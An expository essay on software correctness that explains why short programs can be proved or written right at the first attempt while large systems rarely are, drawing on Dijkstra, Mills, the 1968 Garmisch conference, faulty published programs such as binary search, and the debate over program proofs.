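# Why short programs can be right at the first attempt and large software cannot

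## What a correct program is, and why a short one can be checked completely

A programmer writes software as text in a programming language, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions the machine can carry out. Researchers in software correctness study whether a program does the right thing in every case, and how anyone could know. A careful programmer can write ten lines that are right before any machine has run them, but nobody has made a large system that way. Since the late 1960s, researchers have tried to explain, measure and close this gap.

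A program can be correct only relative to a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do. *Structured Programming* (Mills, 1986) gives the usual definition. A program is correct if, for every starting value the specification permits, it finishes with a value the specification accepts for that start. This includes inputs that nobody will ever type. The definition does not cover whether the specification itself is sensible.

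A program's state is all the values it holds at one moment. In *New Math of Computer Programming* (1975), Mills treated a whole program as a rule that turns one state into another. A fault is a mistake in the program text, which programmers mostly call a "bug" or "defect". A failure occurs when the running program does something its specification forbids. A fault can exist for years without causing a failure. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault dormant until it makes the state wrong, and note that many wrong states never affect anything outside the program, where a user would notice.

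The two main ways to look for faults are testing and formal verification. Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification, so it gives evidence about those inputs. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets its specification for all inputs.

"First attempt" can mean the first run, the first release or the first use with real consequences. The claim that large software cannot be right at the first attempt is much stronger for some of these meanings than for others.

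The claim that large software cannot be right is strongest for the first run, when a machine first executes the program. Mills, who worked at IBM and championed careful reasoning about programs, describes a language-processing system of some 35,000 lines. Its developers checked it by reasoning about the code and did no debugging before they tested the whole system. Those tests found 2.5 errors per thousand instructions, or nearly ninety errors in total if each instruction takes one line. This is a very good result, but the program still had errors on its first run.

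The claim is weaker for the first release, which users receive after testing and repair. The core of the same system, about 20,000 instructions, had by then run for two years after its tests with no errors detected. Undetected faults may have remained, and 20,000 instructions is small next to an operating system, but this record does rule out a flat claim that the first release is never correct.

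Taken literally, the claim is false if the first attempt means the first time somebody relies on the program and a failure would have real consequences. A program with many faults can still work well enough on that occasion if none of them causes a serious failure. Mills mentions the software for NASA's Apollo programme, which some 400 programmers worked on for three years. Whatever faults it contained did not prevent the programme from taking men to the Moon several times. Knowing beforehand that the faults would not prevent this is a different and harder problem.

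### The largest of four numbers

The following program takes four integers, a, b, c and d, and returns the largest. The sign := means "takes the value of".

```
largest := a
if b > largest then largest := b
if c > largest then largest := c
if d > largest then largest := d
return largest
```

Its specification has two parts: the result equals one of the inputs, and no input exceeds the result. Without the first part, a program that always returned the largest integer the machine can store would count as correct. Without the second, so would a program that always returned `a`.

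Each of the three comparisons can go two ways, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, a path being one complete route through the program. The inputs themselves are far more numerous (about 3.4 × 10^38 combinations if each integer takes 32 bits), but the program never does anything with them except ask which of two is greater. Only their ordering matters. Four numbers can stand in 75 different orderings once we allow ties, and they spread over the paths like this:

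| Does b replace the stored value? | Does c? | Does d? | Result | Orderings that take this path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | a | 26 |
| yes | no | no | b | 20 |
| no | yes | no | c | 10 |
| yes | yes | no | c | 6 |
| no | no | yes | d | 6 |
| yes | no | yes | d | 4 |
| no | yes | yes | d | 2 |
| yes | yes | yes | d | 1 |

A patient reader could go through all 75. There is no need to, because one sentence about the running maximum covers them: *after each comparison, the stored value equals one of the numbers examined so far, and none of those numbers exceeds it.*

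The sentence is true after the first line, because the program has examined only a and the stored value is a. Now suppose the sentence is true just before any one of the comparisons, and call the new number x. If x is greater than the stored value, the program stores x. Every earlier number was no greater than the old stored value, so it is less than x, and the sentence is still true. If x is less than or equal to the stored value, the program changes nothing, and the sentence is still true because x does not exceed the stored value. After the last comparison, "the numbers examined so far" are all four inputs, so the sentence is now the same as the specification.

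That check is complete, and it would not be any longer for a program that compared four thousand numbers in the same way. It is an ordinary human proof, and in formal verification a machine would check the same steps.

The pattern used for the running maximum works for other programs too. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1969) applied it to a two-line fragment of a program for finding remainders. The fragment halves a number dd and then, if dd is no greater than another number r, subtracts dd from r. Dijkstra wanted to show that if r is at least 0 and less than dd beforehand, the same is true afterwards. After the halving, r is less than twice the new dd. If r is already less than the new dd, the fragment leaves r unchanged. Otherwise, the subtraction brings r below dd without making it negative, so the relation holds in both cases.

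Few programmers write any of this down. Dijkstra expected his proof of a simple search loop to irritate competent readers, because the loop would seem obviously right to them. He thought they were unknowingly relying on a theorem they had once convinced themselves of and then forgotten. This seems a fair account of how somebody gets ten lines right at the first run. The lines are of a familiar kind, and the programmer checks them quickly in their head.

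The programmer can also use the argument to find mistakes. Suppose the third line mistakenly reads "if c > a then largest := c". With the inputs 1, 9, 5 and 2, the program stores 9, overwrites it with 5 and returns 5, which is wrong. With 1, 9, 5 and 12, it makes the same bad overwrite, but then replaces the 5 with 12 and returns the right answer, so the output doesn't show that the stored value was briefly wrong. With 4, 3, 2 and 1, the mistake has no effect. Only 5 of the 75 orderings give a wrong answer.

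*Structural Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, states that a test can reveal a fault only when running the faulty part causes a failure. Even eight tests, one for each path in the table, could miss this mistake. All five orderings that fail are on the path where b alone replaces the stored value, and the program gives the right result for the other fifteen orderings on that path. A reader who tries to show that the running-maximum sentence still holds after the third line will see immediately that it may not, because nothing stops c from replacing a larger b.

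### What grows with size

A program with twenty two-way branches in a row has 2^20 = 1,048,576 paths if the branches are independent, meaning that any combination of outcomes can occur. A reader who checked one path a second, day and night, would finish in about twelve days. With forty branches, the same reader would need almost 35,000 years.

In *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, Dijkstra counted the steps of reasoning needed to check a program with N such branches by two methods. If the reader follows every path separately, each of the 2^N paths takes N steps, so the total is N × 2^N. If the reader first works out the net effect of each branch, which takes two steps per branch (one for each way it can go), and then reasons only about the net effects, which takes N more, the total is 3N. For the three comparisons above, the first method takes 24 steps and the second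 takes 9. For twenty branches, the first takes 20,971,520 and the second takes 60.

Checking 60 steps is an afternoon's work, but this saving depends on being able to describe simply what each piece does. Dijkstra himself noted that if the descriptions are unwieldy enough, understanding the whole becomes "an exploding task" again. In the largest-of-four program, one short sentence serves for every branch. A payroll program might have branches for overtime, pension contributions, part-year employment and court-ordered deductions, and the effect of each may depend on what the others have done. A true statement of the net effect could be nearly as long as the code.

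Something similar happens between components, the parts of a program that programmers write and check as units. Two components may interact if one can change state that the other reads. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n components, which is 6 for 4 components, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000.

In a sensibly designed system, the components in most of those pairs don't affect each other. If each of the 100 components can interact with only four others, 200 pairs are left. But someone still needs grounds for believing that the components in the other 4,750 pairs are separate. Groups of three matter too, and 100 components form 161,700 of them.

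How an interaction goes wrong is easiest to see in a small case. Dijkstra describes a variable that counts the lines printed on the current page. The program prints a line and then adds one to the count, so between those two actions the count is false. This is harmless while nothing else looks at it. If another component reads the count in that gap to decide whether a heading will fit, it can get the wrong answer, although the author of each component, checking it alone, would find nothing amiss. (From the number of components Dijkstra also derived a formula for the chance that all of them are right.)

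The entire state of the largest-of-four program is five numbers, and its justification is one sentence, so a reader can keep both in mind while checking any line. Someone checking one of a hundred components has to rely on memory or documents for what the other ninety-nine do, and some of that information will be out of date. Dijkstra wrote that he had "a very small head" and had better respect its limits. He compared the effect of size to searching a telephone directory for the owner of a given number, which means scanning a few columns for a village but is a major data-processing task for a city.

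Mills was more hopeful. He thought the top-level design of a 100,000-line system could be checked in the same way as ten lines of code. In both cases the reader compares one function with the handful of functions from which the programmer built it, and ignores how those work inside, so no one has to keep the whole system in mind. He conceded that the description of such a function might take two lines of mathematics or a hundred pages of English, and that a hundred pages leave more room for ambiguity and mistakes. His remedy was well-run teams whose members check each other's work. The two men agree about the method, but whether the descriptions stay short and exact enough for people to use as a system grows depends on the system.

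### Meeting the specification and doing what the user wanted

Suppose the four integers are readings from four thermometers, and a broken one reports 9999. The program returns 9999, which meets its specification but is useless to a user who wanted the highest temperature in the building.

Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure too. In their taxonomy, a service fails either because it does not comply with the specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The narrower definition given earlier, on which a failure is always a breach of the specification, makes it clearer where the mistake is. Here the mistake is in the specification, and the program text contains no fault. A proof of correctness would succeed, because it compares the program with the specification and the two agree.

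Practitioners have long drawn this distinction, and some have used it to question the value of correctness proofs. In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) of *Communications of the ACM*, a developer of statistical software divided errors into those in the implementation and those in the specification, and could not recall one instance in ten years when a proof of correctness would have been useful. This is one person's experience, in a field where formal proofs were scarce anyway, but it shows that a working programmer could take faults seriously and still doubt that proofs were the remedy.

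In real projects it can be hard to tell which sort of mistake has been made. IBM delivered an 85,000-line information system to the *New York Times* in 1971 and maintained it for the first year, during which it needed 25 changes. By Mills's account, about a third were changes to the external specification, a third were definite errors, and a third could be classed as either.

The same difficulty came up in replies to an online post, *Learning to get things right first time*, which proposed training programmers to write code with no chance to test it, as practice for problems that allow only one attempt, such as giving an artificial intelligence good values. One commenter with long experience in the software industry replied that people cannot write faultless formal requirements for anything non-trivial, so the exercise would fail before any code was written. Another pointed out that a proof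 does not show whether the specification describes what we actually want.

The reply about requirements is too strong if it covers short programs. Anyone can read the two-part specification of the largest-of-four program and ask whether it is what they need, though they would have to think of the broken thermometer. The specification of a large system is itself long, so its readers have as much trouble keeping it all in mind as they have with the program. Usually they have no other document to check it against and can only ask the people who requested the system.

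## 1968 to 1972: Dijkstra's argument from the number of parts

In October 1968 the NATO Science Committee brought more than fifty people to Garmisch, in Germany, to discuss what was going wrong with software. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969) reports the meeting, drawing on working papers, notes and tape recordings. Much of the complaint was about size. One participant, Kolence, saw no crisis in sorting routines or payroll programs and thought the trouble lay with large systems. Participants often cited IBM's operating system OS/360 as an example, and one speaker estimated the work on it at 5,000 man-years or more. Participants laughed when somebody asked how many errors people should accept in a system of a million instructions and was told "seven".

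Some people were less pessimistic. Hastings, who worked with about fourteen large OS/360 installations, found their users reasonably satisfied, and Buxton reckoned that 99 per cent of computers worked tolerably well. But half a century later, Randell (2018) still saw problems like those of 1968 in some large custom-built projects.

The historian Haigh (2010), in *Dijkstra's Crisis*, warns against taking the views expressed at the meeting as those of the whole industry. Of its 53 full participants, 28 had contributed to the programming language Algol, and none managed ordinary business programming. He thinks the phrase "software crisis" spread mainly through the lecture Dijkstra gave in 1972 as winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Dijkstra also explained why size should matter so much, and his explanation holds up however bad things were in 1968.

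### Why nobody can try every case

Dijkstra's university owned a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Each integer can take 2^27 values, so there are 2^54 possible multiplications, or about 18 million billion. Dijkstra, in *On the reliability of programs*, put the machine's speed at 2^14 multiplications a second. At that rate, trying them all takes 2^40 seconds, which he rounded to 30,000 years. (In *Notes on Structured Programming* he is more cautious and says over 10,000.)

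Faster machines don't make it practical to test every case. A processor doing a billion multiplications a second would finish Dijkstra's list in about seven months, but today's processors multiply 64-bit integers, and testing all 2^128 pairs at the same speed would take around 10^22 years.

Dijkstra gave two reasons for requiring every possible multiplication to be right, even though the machine would perform almost none of them in its working life. Nobody knows in advance which few it will have to do. And a programmer who writes a × b wants to think about "the product" without asking what the numbers are, which is only safe if every multiplication works.

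A sample of tests can easily miss a fault. Suppose the circuit gives a wrong answer whenever the first number has one particular value, and a right answer otherwise. It would get about 134 million multiplications wrong, yet a million random tests would have less than a 1% chance of hitting any of them. Someone who knew how the circuit worked might guess which value to try, but a tester who could see only the inputs and outputs would have no reason to pick it.

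This is the background to Dijkstra's best-known remark, that tests can reveal that a program has bugs but can never prove that it has none. The remark is too strong on its own, because one test for each of the 75 orderings would prove the largest-of-four program correct. But we know that 75 tests are enough only because we have read the program and seen that it does nothing with its inputs except compare them. Dijkstra allowed for this. He wrote that by studying a mechanism's internal structure, people can convince themselves that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. He ruled out establishing correctness by testing a black box, a mechanism whose inside the tester ignores.

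At Garmisch, Dijkstra called testing a very inefficient way of convincing oneself that a program is correct. Llewelyn, who was designing acceptance tests for software, replied that testing is one of the foundations of all science. This is true, but programmers, unlike scientists, can also read the text of what they are testing.

### The chance that every part is right

The second argument concerns the parts of a program. Suppose it has N components, each of which is right with probability p, and suppose that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all of them are right is p multiplied by itself N times:

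P = p^N

Dijkstra treated this as an upper limit on the chance that the whole program works, because even if every component is right, the programmer may have connected them wrongly.

| Number of components | Chance that all are right if p = 0.99 | Chance that all are right if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

A programmer who gets 99 components in 100 right is doing well, and will probably get a program of ten components right, but almost certainly not a program of a thousand. For an even chance of getting the larger program right, the probability p that each component is right has to be about 0.9993, or one wrong component in about 1,400.

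Dijkstra pointed out that assembling the thousand components into a hundred larger ones would not help, because p^(N/2) × p^(N/2) is still p^N. If p = 0.999, a group of ten components is right with probability 0.999^10, or about 0.99, and a hundred such groups are all right with probability 0.37, the same as for the thousand separate components. There are fewer groups than components, but each group is more likely to contain a mistake. Grouping can help if it leads somebody to check each group and repair the mistakes they find, because the checking raises p.

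The same argument works for lines of text. Let d be the average number of faults per line and L the number of lines. If d is small, the chance that a line has no faults is about 1 − d, and the chance that all L lines have none is (1 − d)^L, which is very close to e^(−dL), where e is about 2.718 and dL is the expected number of faults. The next table uses one fault per thousand lines, a round figure for illustration, since measured fault densities differ widely between projects.

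| Lines | Expected faults | Chance of no fault at all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | about 4 in 10^44 |

In this calculation, the programmer makes mistakes at the same rate on line 20 and line 100,000, yet there is still a gap between short and long programs. Difficulties that come with size, such as interactions between components and out-of-date documents, would widen the gap further.

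A good record with short programs is therefore also weak evidence about long ones. Mills's 35,000-line language system showed 2.5 errors per thousand instructions in its first tests. A programmer who made errors at that rate would still write an error-free 20-line program 95% of the time, but the chance of writing 35,000 error-free lines would be about 1 in 10^38.

A tenfold improvement in programming only allows programs to be ten times as long with the same chance of being free of faults. At one fault per thousand lines, a program of about 700 lines has an even chance of having none. With a tenth as many faults per line, that length rises to about 7,000 lines. Dijkstra set out to see whether programming ability could rise by a factor of ten. By his account, the power of computers had grown a thousandfold in ten to fifteen years, and ambitions had grown with it.

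### How far the assumptions hold

Mistakes in real programs are not independent. If a team misunderstands how dates are stored, all of its components may be wrong together. This makes the formula too pessimistic. Suppose a hundred teams write ten components each, and each team gets either all ten right (99% of the time) or all ten wrong. Every component is still right with probability 0.99, but the chance that all thousand are right is 0.99^100, or 0.37, instead of 0.00004. The chance still falls as the program grows, and with ten times as many teams it is back to 0.00004.

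The historian who blogs as egdaylight instead sees the weak point in the assumption that any component could interact with any other. On this reading, Dijkstra's remedy was to structure programs so that most components can't. The formula itself doesn't strictly depend on that assumption, since a program with a thousand isolated components still contains a fault if one of them does. But isolation limits the damage the fault can do and makes each component easier to get right.

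The assumption that all components are equally likely to be right matters much less. If they differ, the program's probability of being right is the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose 900 of the thousand components are certain to be right and the other hundred have a 90% chance each, so that the average is still 0.99. The chance that all are right is then 0.00003, about the same as before. But if someone can identify the hundred weak components and raise each to 0.99, the chance for the whole program rises to 0.37.

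The most doubtful assumption is that every fault counts. P is the chance that a program has no faults, but a program with faults can still do its job. Naur and Randell recorded evidence of this in the discussions at Garmisch. Harr described software for electronic telephone exchanges that had to be out of service for no more than two hours in forty years. His team planned for the system to still have errors when it went live, which it did, so they protected its crucial tables from damage. Smith had experimented on a time-sharing system called JOSS by pressing a button that corrupted its data, once or twice an hour at the busiest time of day. Sometimes the whole system went down and restarted, but nobody complained.

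If only one fault in a hundred can do serious harm, the d in the formula should be a hundred times smaller, and 100,000 lines with a hundred faults have a 37% chance of containing no harmful one, compared with the earlier figure of 4 in 10^44. But nobody knows the fraction beforehand, and it depends on how the software is used. Smith's users could wait a minute and carry on. Randell asked the meeting whether any of the good systems were good enough for people's lives to depend on them from second to second.

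I therefore think the formula is a strong reason to doubt that a large program will be free of faults, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will be useful.

### Building the program and the argument together

Since a black box can't be checked from outside and p has to be very close to 1, Dijkstra concluded that programmers must use the program's internal structure. He asked which kinds of program can be proved correct without too much work and proposed writing only those, which is what "structured programming" originally meant. He preferred this to proving finished programs correct because he expected the labour of doing so to grow explosively with program size.

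In practice, structured programming meant building every program from three arrangements: one step after another, a choice between steps, and a repeated step. Each has one way in and one way out, so from outside it looks like a single action. Programmers of the time also used the "goto" statement, which jumps to any labelled point in the program. Dijkstra wanted to abolish it because, with enough jumps, a reader can't easily tell what the program has done before it reaches a given line.

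Dijkstra matched each arrangement with a way of reasoning. Enumeration, which means going through the steps and cases one by one, covers sequences and choices. Mathematical induction covers repetition. As in the argument about the running maximum, whatever is true before a loop starts and stays true through each round is true when the loop ends. Abstraction means naming a piece of program and then relying only on what it does, not how it does it.

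All three appear in his program for finding the remainder when a is divided by d (where a is at least 0 and d is greater than 0):

```
r := a
dd := d
while dd <= r do dd := 2 * dd
while dd is not equal to d do
    dd := dd / 2
    if dd <= r then r := r - dd
return r
```

With a = 47 and d = 5, the first loop doubles dd from 5 to 80, where it exceeds 47. The second loop repeatedly halves dd. When dd is 40, the loop subtracts it from r, leaving 7. At 20 and 10, r doesn't change. At 5, the loop subtracts once more, leaving 2, the correct remainder.

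The proof uses two facts. The first is that r is at least 0 and less than dd. This is true when the first loop ends, and each pass through the second loop keeps it true, because the loop's body is the halving fragment checked earlier by enumeration. By induction, it is still true when the second loop ends with dd equal to d, so r is then less than d. The second fact is that r always differs from a by a multiple of d, because r starts equal to a and the program only subtracts d, 2d, 4d and so on from it. Since the final r is also between 0 and d − 1, it is the remainder. Both loops stop, because doubling dd eventually takes it past r, and the second loop undoes the doublings one at a time.

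A programmer could have found the program by starting from the proof. The goal is to have r less than d. This may be false at the start, but r is always less than some large enough multiple of d. So the first loop finds such a multiple, and the second reduces it to d while keeping r below it. Dijkstra reported that he had worked from the requirements of the proof to the program in some very difficult tasks.

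Dijkstra was clear that the proof assumes exact arithmetic on integers up to 2a, which a real machine can provide only if 2a does not exceed its largest integer. He did not expect programmers to write out a proof for every loop, since then they could never finish a large program. He hoped they would collect standard theorems and cite them by name, as geometers do.

The formula P = p^N still holds. The method can raise p and keep the amount of reasoning roughly in proportion to the length of the program, but people make mistakes in reasoning too. If checking by argument catches nine faults in ten, a rate of one fault per thousand lines falls to one per ten thousand, and a program of 100,000 lines still has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of having no faults. Doing much better requires checking that is far more reliable than a careful person, which is one reason researchers later turned to machine-checked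 proofs.

### A thousand times as large

Dijkstra thought people find it very hard to take differences in scale seriously. A baby crawls at about one mile an hour and a supersonic jet flies at a thousand, but they differ in more than speed, since each can do things the other can't. He held that even a hundredfold difference makes two things "utterly incomparable". So he refused to present a small program and tell his readers to write one a thousand times as large in the same way.

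In the tables above, each extra line lowers the chance that a program has no errors by the same small proportion, so there is no length at which programs suddenly become unmanageable. But these reductions compound, and a programmer who is nearly always right at 20 lines is almost never right at 20,000.

The warning also applies to Dijkstra's own evidence, which came from experiments with small programs. In 1969 he admitted that he had no experimental evidence for really large ones, though he firmly believed his methods would lead to them. He tried to make up for this by analysing the effects of size directly, as in his count of reasoning steps, but there he assumed that the pieces had short descriptions.

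An early outside trial gave Dijkstra partial support. In *Structured Software Study*, done for the US Air Force, McGonagle (1974) tested whether programmers could work from *Notes on Structured Programming* alone. The first attempts failed, so he wrote out explicit principles and used them to develop part of a simulator for a small computer, the PDP-11. He concluded that structured programming could improve aerospace software, but that programmers would need more guidance than Dijkstra's paper gave them.

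## 1969 to 2026: Short programs that were published, or proved, with faults

At one fault per thousand lines, a 20-line program has a 98% chance of containing none. Yet readers have found faults in programs not much longer than that, which experts had published as models of careful work, sometimes with a proof. Nobody knows how common such cases are among published short programs, because people mostly write about the ones that fail. The known cases are still useful because, in a short program, readers can see exactly how the author missed a fault.

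### Naur's text formatter

In 1969 Peter Naur, co-editor of the Garmisch report, published a method for building programs systematically. His example was a short program that arranges text into lines. *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements* (Meyer, 2018) quotes the specification. Blanks or new-line characters separate the input words. The program may break lines only at those characters, must fill each line as far as possible, and must not exceed a fixed number of characters, MAXPOS, on any line. If MAXPOS is 10, "to be or not to be" should become two lines, "to be or" and "not to be".

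Naur's program collects each word in a buffer, a temporary store, and prints it when it reaches the blank or new line that follows. If neither follows the last word, the program never prints it, and the second line of the example comes out as "not to". Gerhart (1976) lists further faults in *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*. The program can print unwanted blanks and line breaks at the beginning, has no explicit way of stopping, and confuses two symbols for the new-line character.

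Naur had supported the program with statements about what must be true at particular points, like the sentence about the running maximum. One was that the character before the word in the buffer was a blank or a new line. The first time the program reaches that point, this is true only if the text begins with a blank or a new line, which Naur had not required. The error was in the first step of his reasoning, which people tend to check least carefully.

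Ralph London then corrected one fault and proved several properties of the corrected program. Gerhart describes this as one of the earliest published attempts to prove a realistic program correct. London showed that the program prints words correctly when it prints them, but not that it prints all of them, and his version still lost the last word.

Other mistakes were in the specification. If MAXPOS, the maximum line length, is 10, no output can meet the specification for a text containing "extraordinary", because the word has 13 letters and the program may not break it. Naur also did not say whether two blanks in a row end one word or two, or how a text ends. If he had required every text to end with a blank, losing a last word with no blank after it would not have counted as a fault.

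Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, used the program to illustrate how to choose tests, and wrote a new specification four times as long as Naur's. Meyer later identified seven "sins" of specification writers, and Colyer (2016), in *On formalism in specifications*, notes that the new specification contains six of them. A program printed in Goodenough and Gerhart's paper also had mistakes. *Correction to "Toward a theory of test data selection"* (1975) repaired three lines in which a reader had noticed missing words and a stray semicolon.

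Meyer wrote the specification in mathematics first and then translated it back into English. His version is half as long as Goodenough and Gerhart's and deals with over-long words. It requires the smallest possible number of new lines, whereas Naur required each line to be filled as far as possible. With MAXPOS at 10, "to be or not" needs one line break, and Meyer's wording allows it after "to", "be" or "or". Only the break after "or" meets Naur's requirement. Meyer may have meant to allow the other two, but a programmer working from his text could not tell.

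### Programs that set everything to zero

Gerhart and Lawrence Yelowitz collected thirteen such cases from papers and textbooks, most of them written by people who were teaching or developing methods for getting programs right. They noticed the mistakes during ordinary reading, without looking for them. They could not settle a few of the cases even after writing to the author.

Several writers had specified sorting as putting a list into order, without saying that the result must contain the same numbers. A program that replaces every number with 0 meets that specification. Gerhart had made a similar mistake when specifying a magic square, an N-by-N grid in which every row, column and main diagonal has the same sum. She forgot to require that the grid contain the numbers from 1 to N². She and Yelowitz had heard of a professor who set this exercise with the same omission, and of a student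 who handed in a program that filled the grid with zeros. They recommended looking for the shortest absurd program that satisfies a specification before writing the real program.

Gerhart and Yelowitz found that none of the mistakes was deep. Ordinary tests or working through an example by hand would have exposed most of them, including three of the four in "proved" programs. The people who wrote the programs had concentrated on the difficult part, or on the point they were teaching, and had neglected the start, the end and the final translation into code. Gerhart and Yelowitz still thought the new methods produced well-designed programs, but recommended testing the programs as well as proving them.

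### Binary search

A binary search finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle element and discarding the half that can't contain the number. In 1973 Donald Knuth, who wrote a standard work on algorithms, warned that many good programmers get binary search wrong the first few times. Jon Bentley once asked new PhD students at Carnegie Mellon University to write one during his first algorithms lecture. Bloch, who was one of the students, recalls in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that most of their programs were wrong.

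Bentley later proved a version of binary search correct, tested it, and published it in his book *Programming Pearls*. Bloch wrote the version in Java's standard library. Both contained the same fault, which went unnoticed in the book for two decades and was in the Java library for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

The faulty line finds the middle position:

```
mid := (low + high) / 2
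```

Java's ordinary integers go up to 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. Suppose the list has 1.2 billion elements, in positions 0 to 1,199,999,999, and the number sought is near the end:

| Step | low | high | low + high | mid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,199,999,999 | 1,199,999,999 | 599,999,999 |
| 2 | 600,000,000 | 1,199,999,999 | 1,799,999,999 | 899,999,999 |
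| 3 | 900,000,000 | 1,199,999,999 | 2,099,999,999 | 1,049,999,999 |
| 4 | 1,050,000,000 | 1,199,999,999 | 2,249,999,999, stored as −2,044,967,297 | −1,022,483,648 |

No element has a negative position, so the program stops with an error. In this list the fault affects only searches that end in the last eighth, and it can't affect lists shorter than about a billion elements. When Bentley wrote his book, nobody had a list that long to test. The usual fix is to compute low + (high − low) / 2, which gives 1,124,999,999 at step 4 and never exceeds high.

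Bentley's reasoning about the search was sound, but his proof wrongly assumed that on a real machine the line would always compute the average of two numbers, as it would with mathematical integers. Dijkstra had stated a limit of this kind for his remainder program. Bentley had raised the question too. An article by Bertrand Meyer in Communications of the ACM quotes him asking how one would prove that the program is free of "word overflow". *A survey of binary search* records that programmers have since argued over whether the fault is in binary search or in the integer type.

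Bloch's corrected line for the language C was also faulty. Within four days, *Binary Searches and Mergesorts Still Broken?* (2006) pointed out that it didn't deal with the cause. The line added the two numbers before converting the sum to a type large enough to hold it, and the C standard does not define the result if that addition overflows. Bloch replaced the line in 2008. The new line has an extra closing bracket, though a compiler would catch that immediately.

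In a series of articles, Meyer presented five wrong binary searches and then a sixth that was, to the best of his knowledge, correct. As printed, the sixth starts with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of n, although the positions in his list start at 1. Given a list of one element, it first checks position 0, which doesn't exist. Starting with 1 and n + 1 would fix this. Meyer had warned that he could not rule out a clerical mistake in the printed program.

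### Machines that almost add one

The programs so far were all written by people trying to get them right. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram searched all possible programs of a very small size for ones that seemed to do a particular job. He used Turing machines, a minimal model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. For each internal state and symbol read, a fixed table determines what the head writes, where it moves and which state comes next. With three states and two symbols, the table has six entries with 12 options each, so there are 12^6, or about three million, possible tables.

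Wolfram looked for machines that add one to a binary number. Of the three-state machines, 8,934 do so for every input. Others seem to work at first but then fail, such as one that is right from 0 to 6 and turns 7 into 9. Those that last longest are right from 0 to 14 and first fail at 15, where one of them returns 20. Among the roughly four billion four-state machines, more than nine million are right for every input, but at least one is right up to 62 and then turns 63 into 72.

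In binary, 7, 15 and 63 consist entirely of 1s, so adding one means carrying through every digit. The machine that fails at 7 makes a few extra moves on its way back and writes wrong digits. A tester who knew this would try such numbers first. Random testing would also do well, at least on the machine that returns 20, which fails whenever the input is one less than a multiple of 16. A hundred random inputs from a large range would catch the fault more than 99% of the time. A tester who worked upwards from 0 could see fifteen right answers and stop just before the first failure.

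Nobody wrote these machines to add one, so we can't use them to estimate how often programmers make mistakes. But they show that a program with six entries can pass a fair number of tests and still be wrong. Wolfram could prove the simplest correct machines right instead of testing them. Seventeen two-state machines are right for every input, and for a given machine, one proof by induction covers all inputs. It shows that if a number ends in 0 followed by m ones, the machine changes that ending to 1 followed by m zeros.

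Some short programs are hard to prove correct. Wolfram ran a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change by the same rule, which was supposed to double its input. It gave the right answer for every input up to 100,000, but he had no way to be sure it always would. In *A simple algorithm with no simple verification*, Csirmaz presents a short sorting program that looks obviously wrong but is correct, and conjectures that it has no straightforward proof.

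Wolfram concludes that any program worth running must do something nobody can foresee, so it may always surprise its users. This is too strong if it covers every property of a program. Nobody can say what number the largest-of-four program will return before seeing the inputs, but its short proof guarantees that no input will exceed that number. Wolfram accepts that some properties of an otherwise unpredictable program can be predicted. Programmers can choose to write programs that are predictable in the ways they care about, as Dijkstra had proposed.

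### Whether proofs of short programs lead anywhere

In May 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs would never give people much confidence in real software. Their paper, "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs", started from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Mathematicians publish about 200,000 theorems a year and later reject some of them, including work by competent people. Trust in a theorem grows as other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to each other and use the result in their own work.

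De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought the proof of a working program would be long, shallow and dull, and that nobody would read it. They agreed that people study and discuss proofs of short, interesting algorithms, but denied that large software is made up of such algorithms. Much of it is error messages, user interfaces and patches, so success with textbook examples gave no reason to expect success with a billing system.

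The replies appeared that November in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI International, compared programmers who rely on tests to geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by drawing diagrams. He called a program a conjecture if it came without a demonstration that it was correct, and wanted the Association for Computing Machinery to require such a demonstration for the programs it published. He was asking for the standard mathematicians ordinarily use, knowing that they sometimes accept false theorems.

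W. D. Maurer, who had taught verification for eight years, answered the paper point by point. He responded to the claim that nobody gets excited about a verification by describing a colleague who could not work out why an eleven-line program for sorting 100 numbers always stops. The program moves along the list, comparing neighbours. If two neighbours are in order, it moves one place right. If not, it swaps them and moves one place left, or right if it is already at the start. Because it moves in both directions, its position doesn't show whether it is closer to finishing.

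Maurer was a mile down the motorway when he saw the answer, and he drove back to tell his colleague. Let U be the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order, and let I be the current position. The quantity 2U − I + 99 falls at every step. A move right without a swap lowers it by 1. A swap lowers U by 1, so the quantity falls by 1 if the program then moves left and by 3 if it moves right. The quantity starts at no more than 9,998 and can't go below zero while the program is running, so the program stops in fewer than 10,000 steps.

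De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought this story proved their point. Maurer could mull over the program while driving because it was compact and interesting, and they doubted that he would do the same for a report writer in an accounting package. They also saw no objective evidence that proving programs correct was even as effective as unsystematic testing.

Maurer had a better answer on size. If a program consists of a main part and n subroutines that it calls, a verifier needs n + 1 proofs, each relying only on what the other parts are supposed to do. After a change to one subroutine, most of the old proofs still hold. A person doesn't have to read every step of the proofs, just as programmers don't read the machine instructions that a compiler produces. This saving depends on short, exact descriptions of the parts, as did the savings that Dijkstra and Mills had hoped for.

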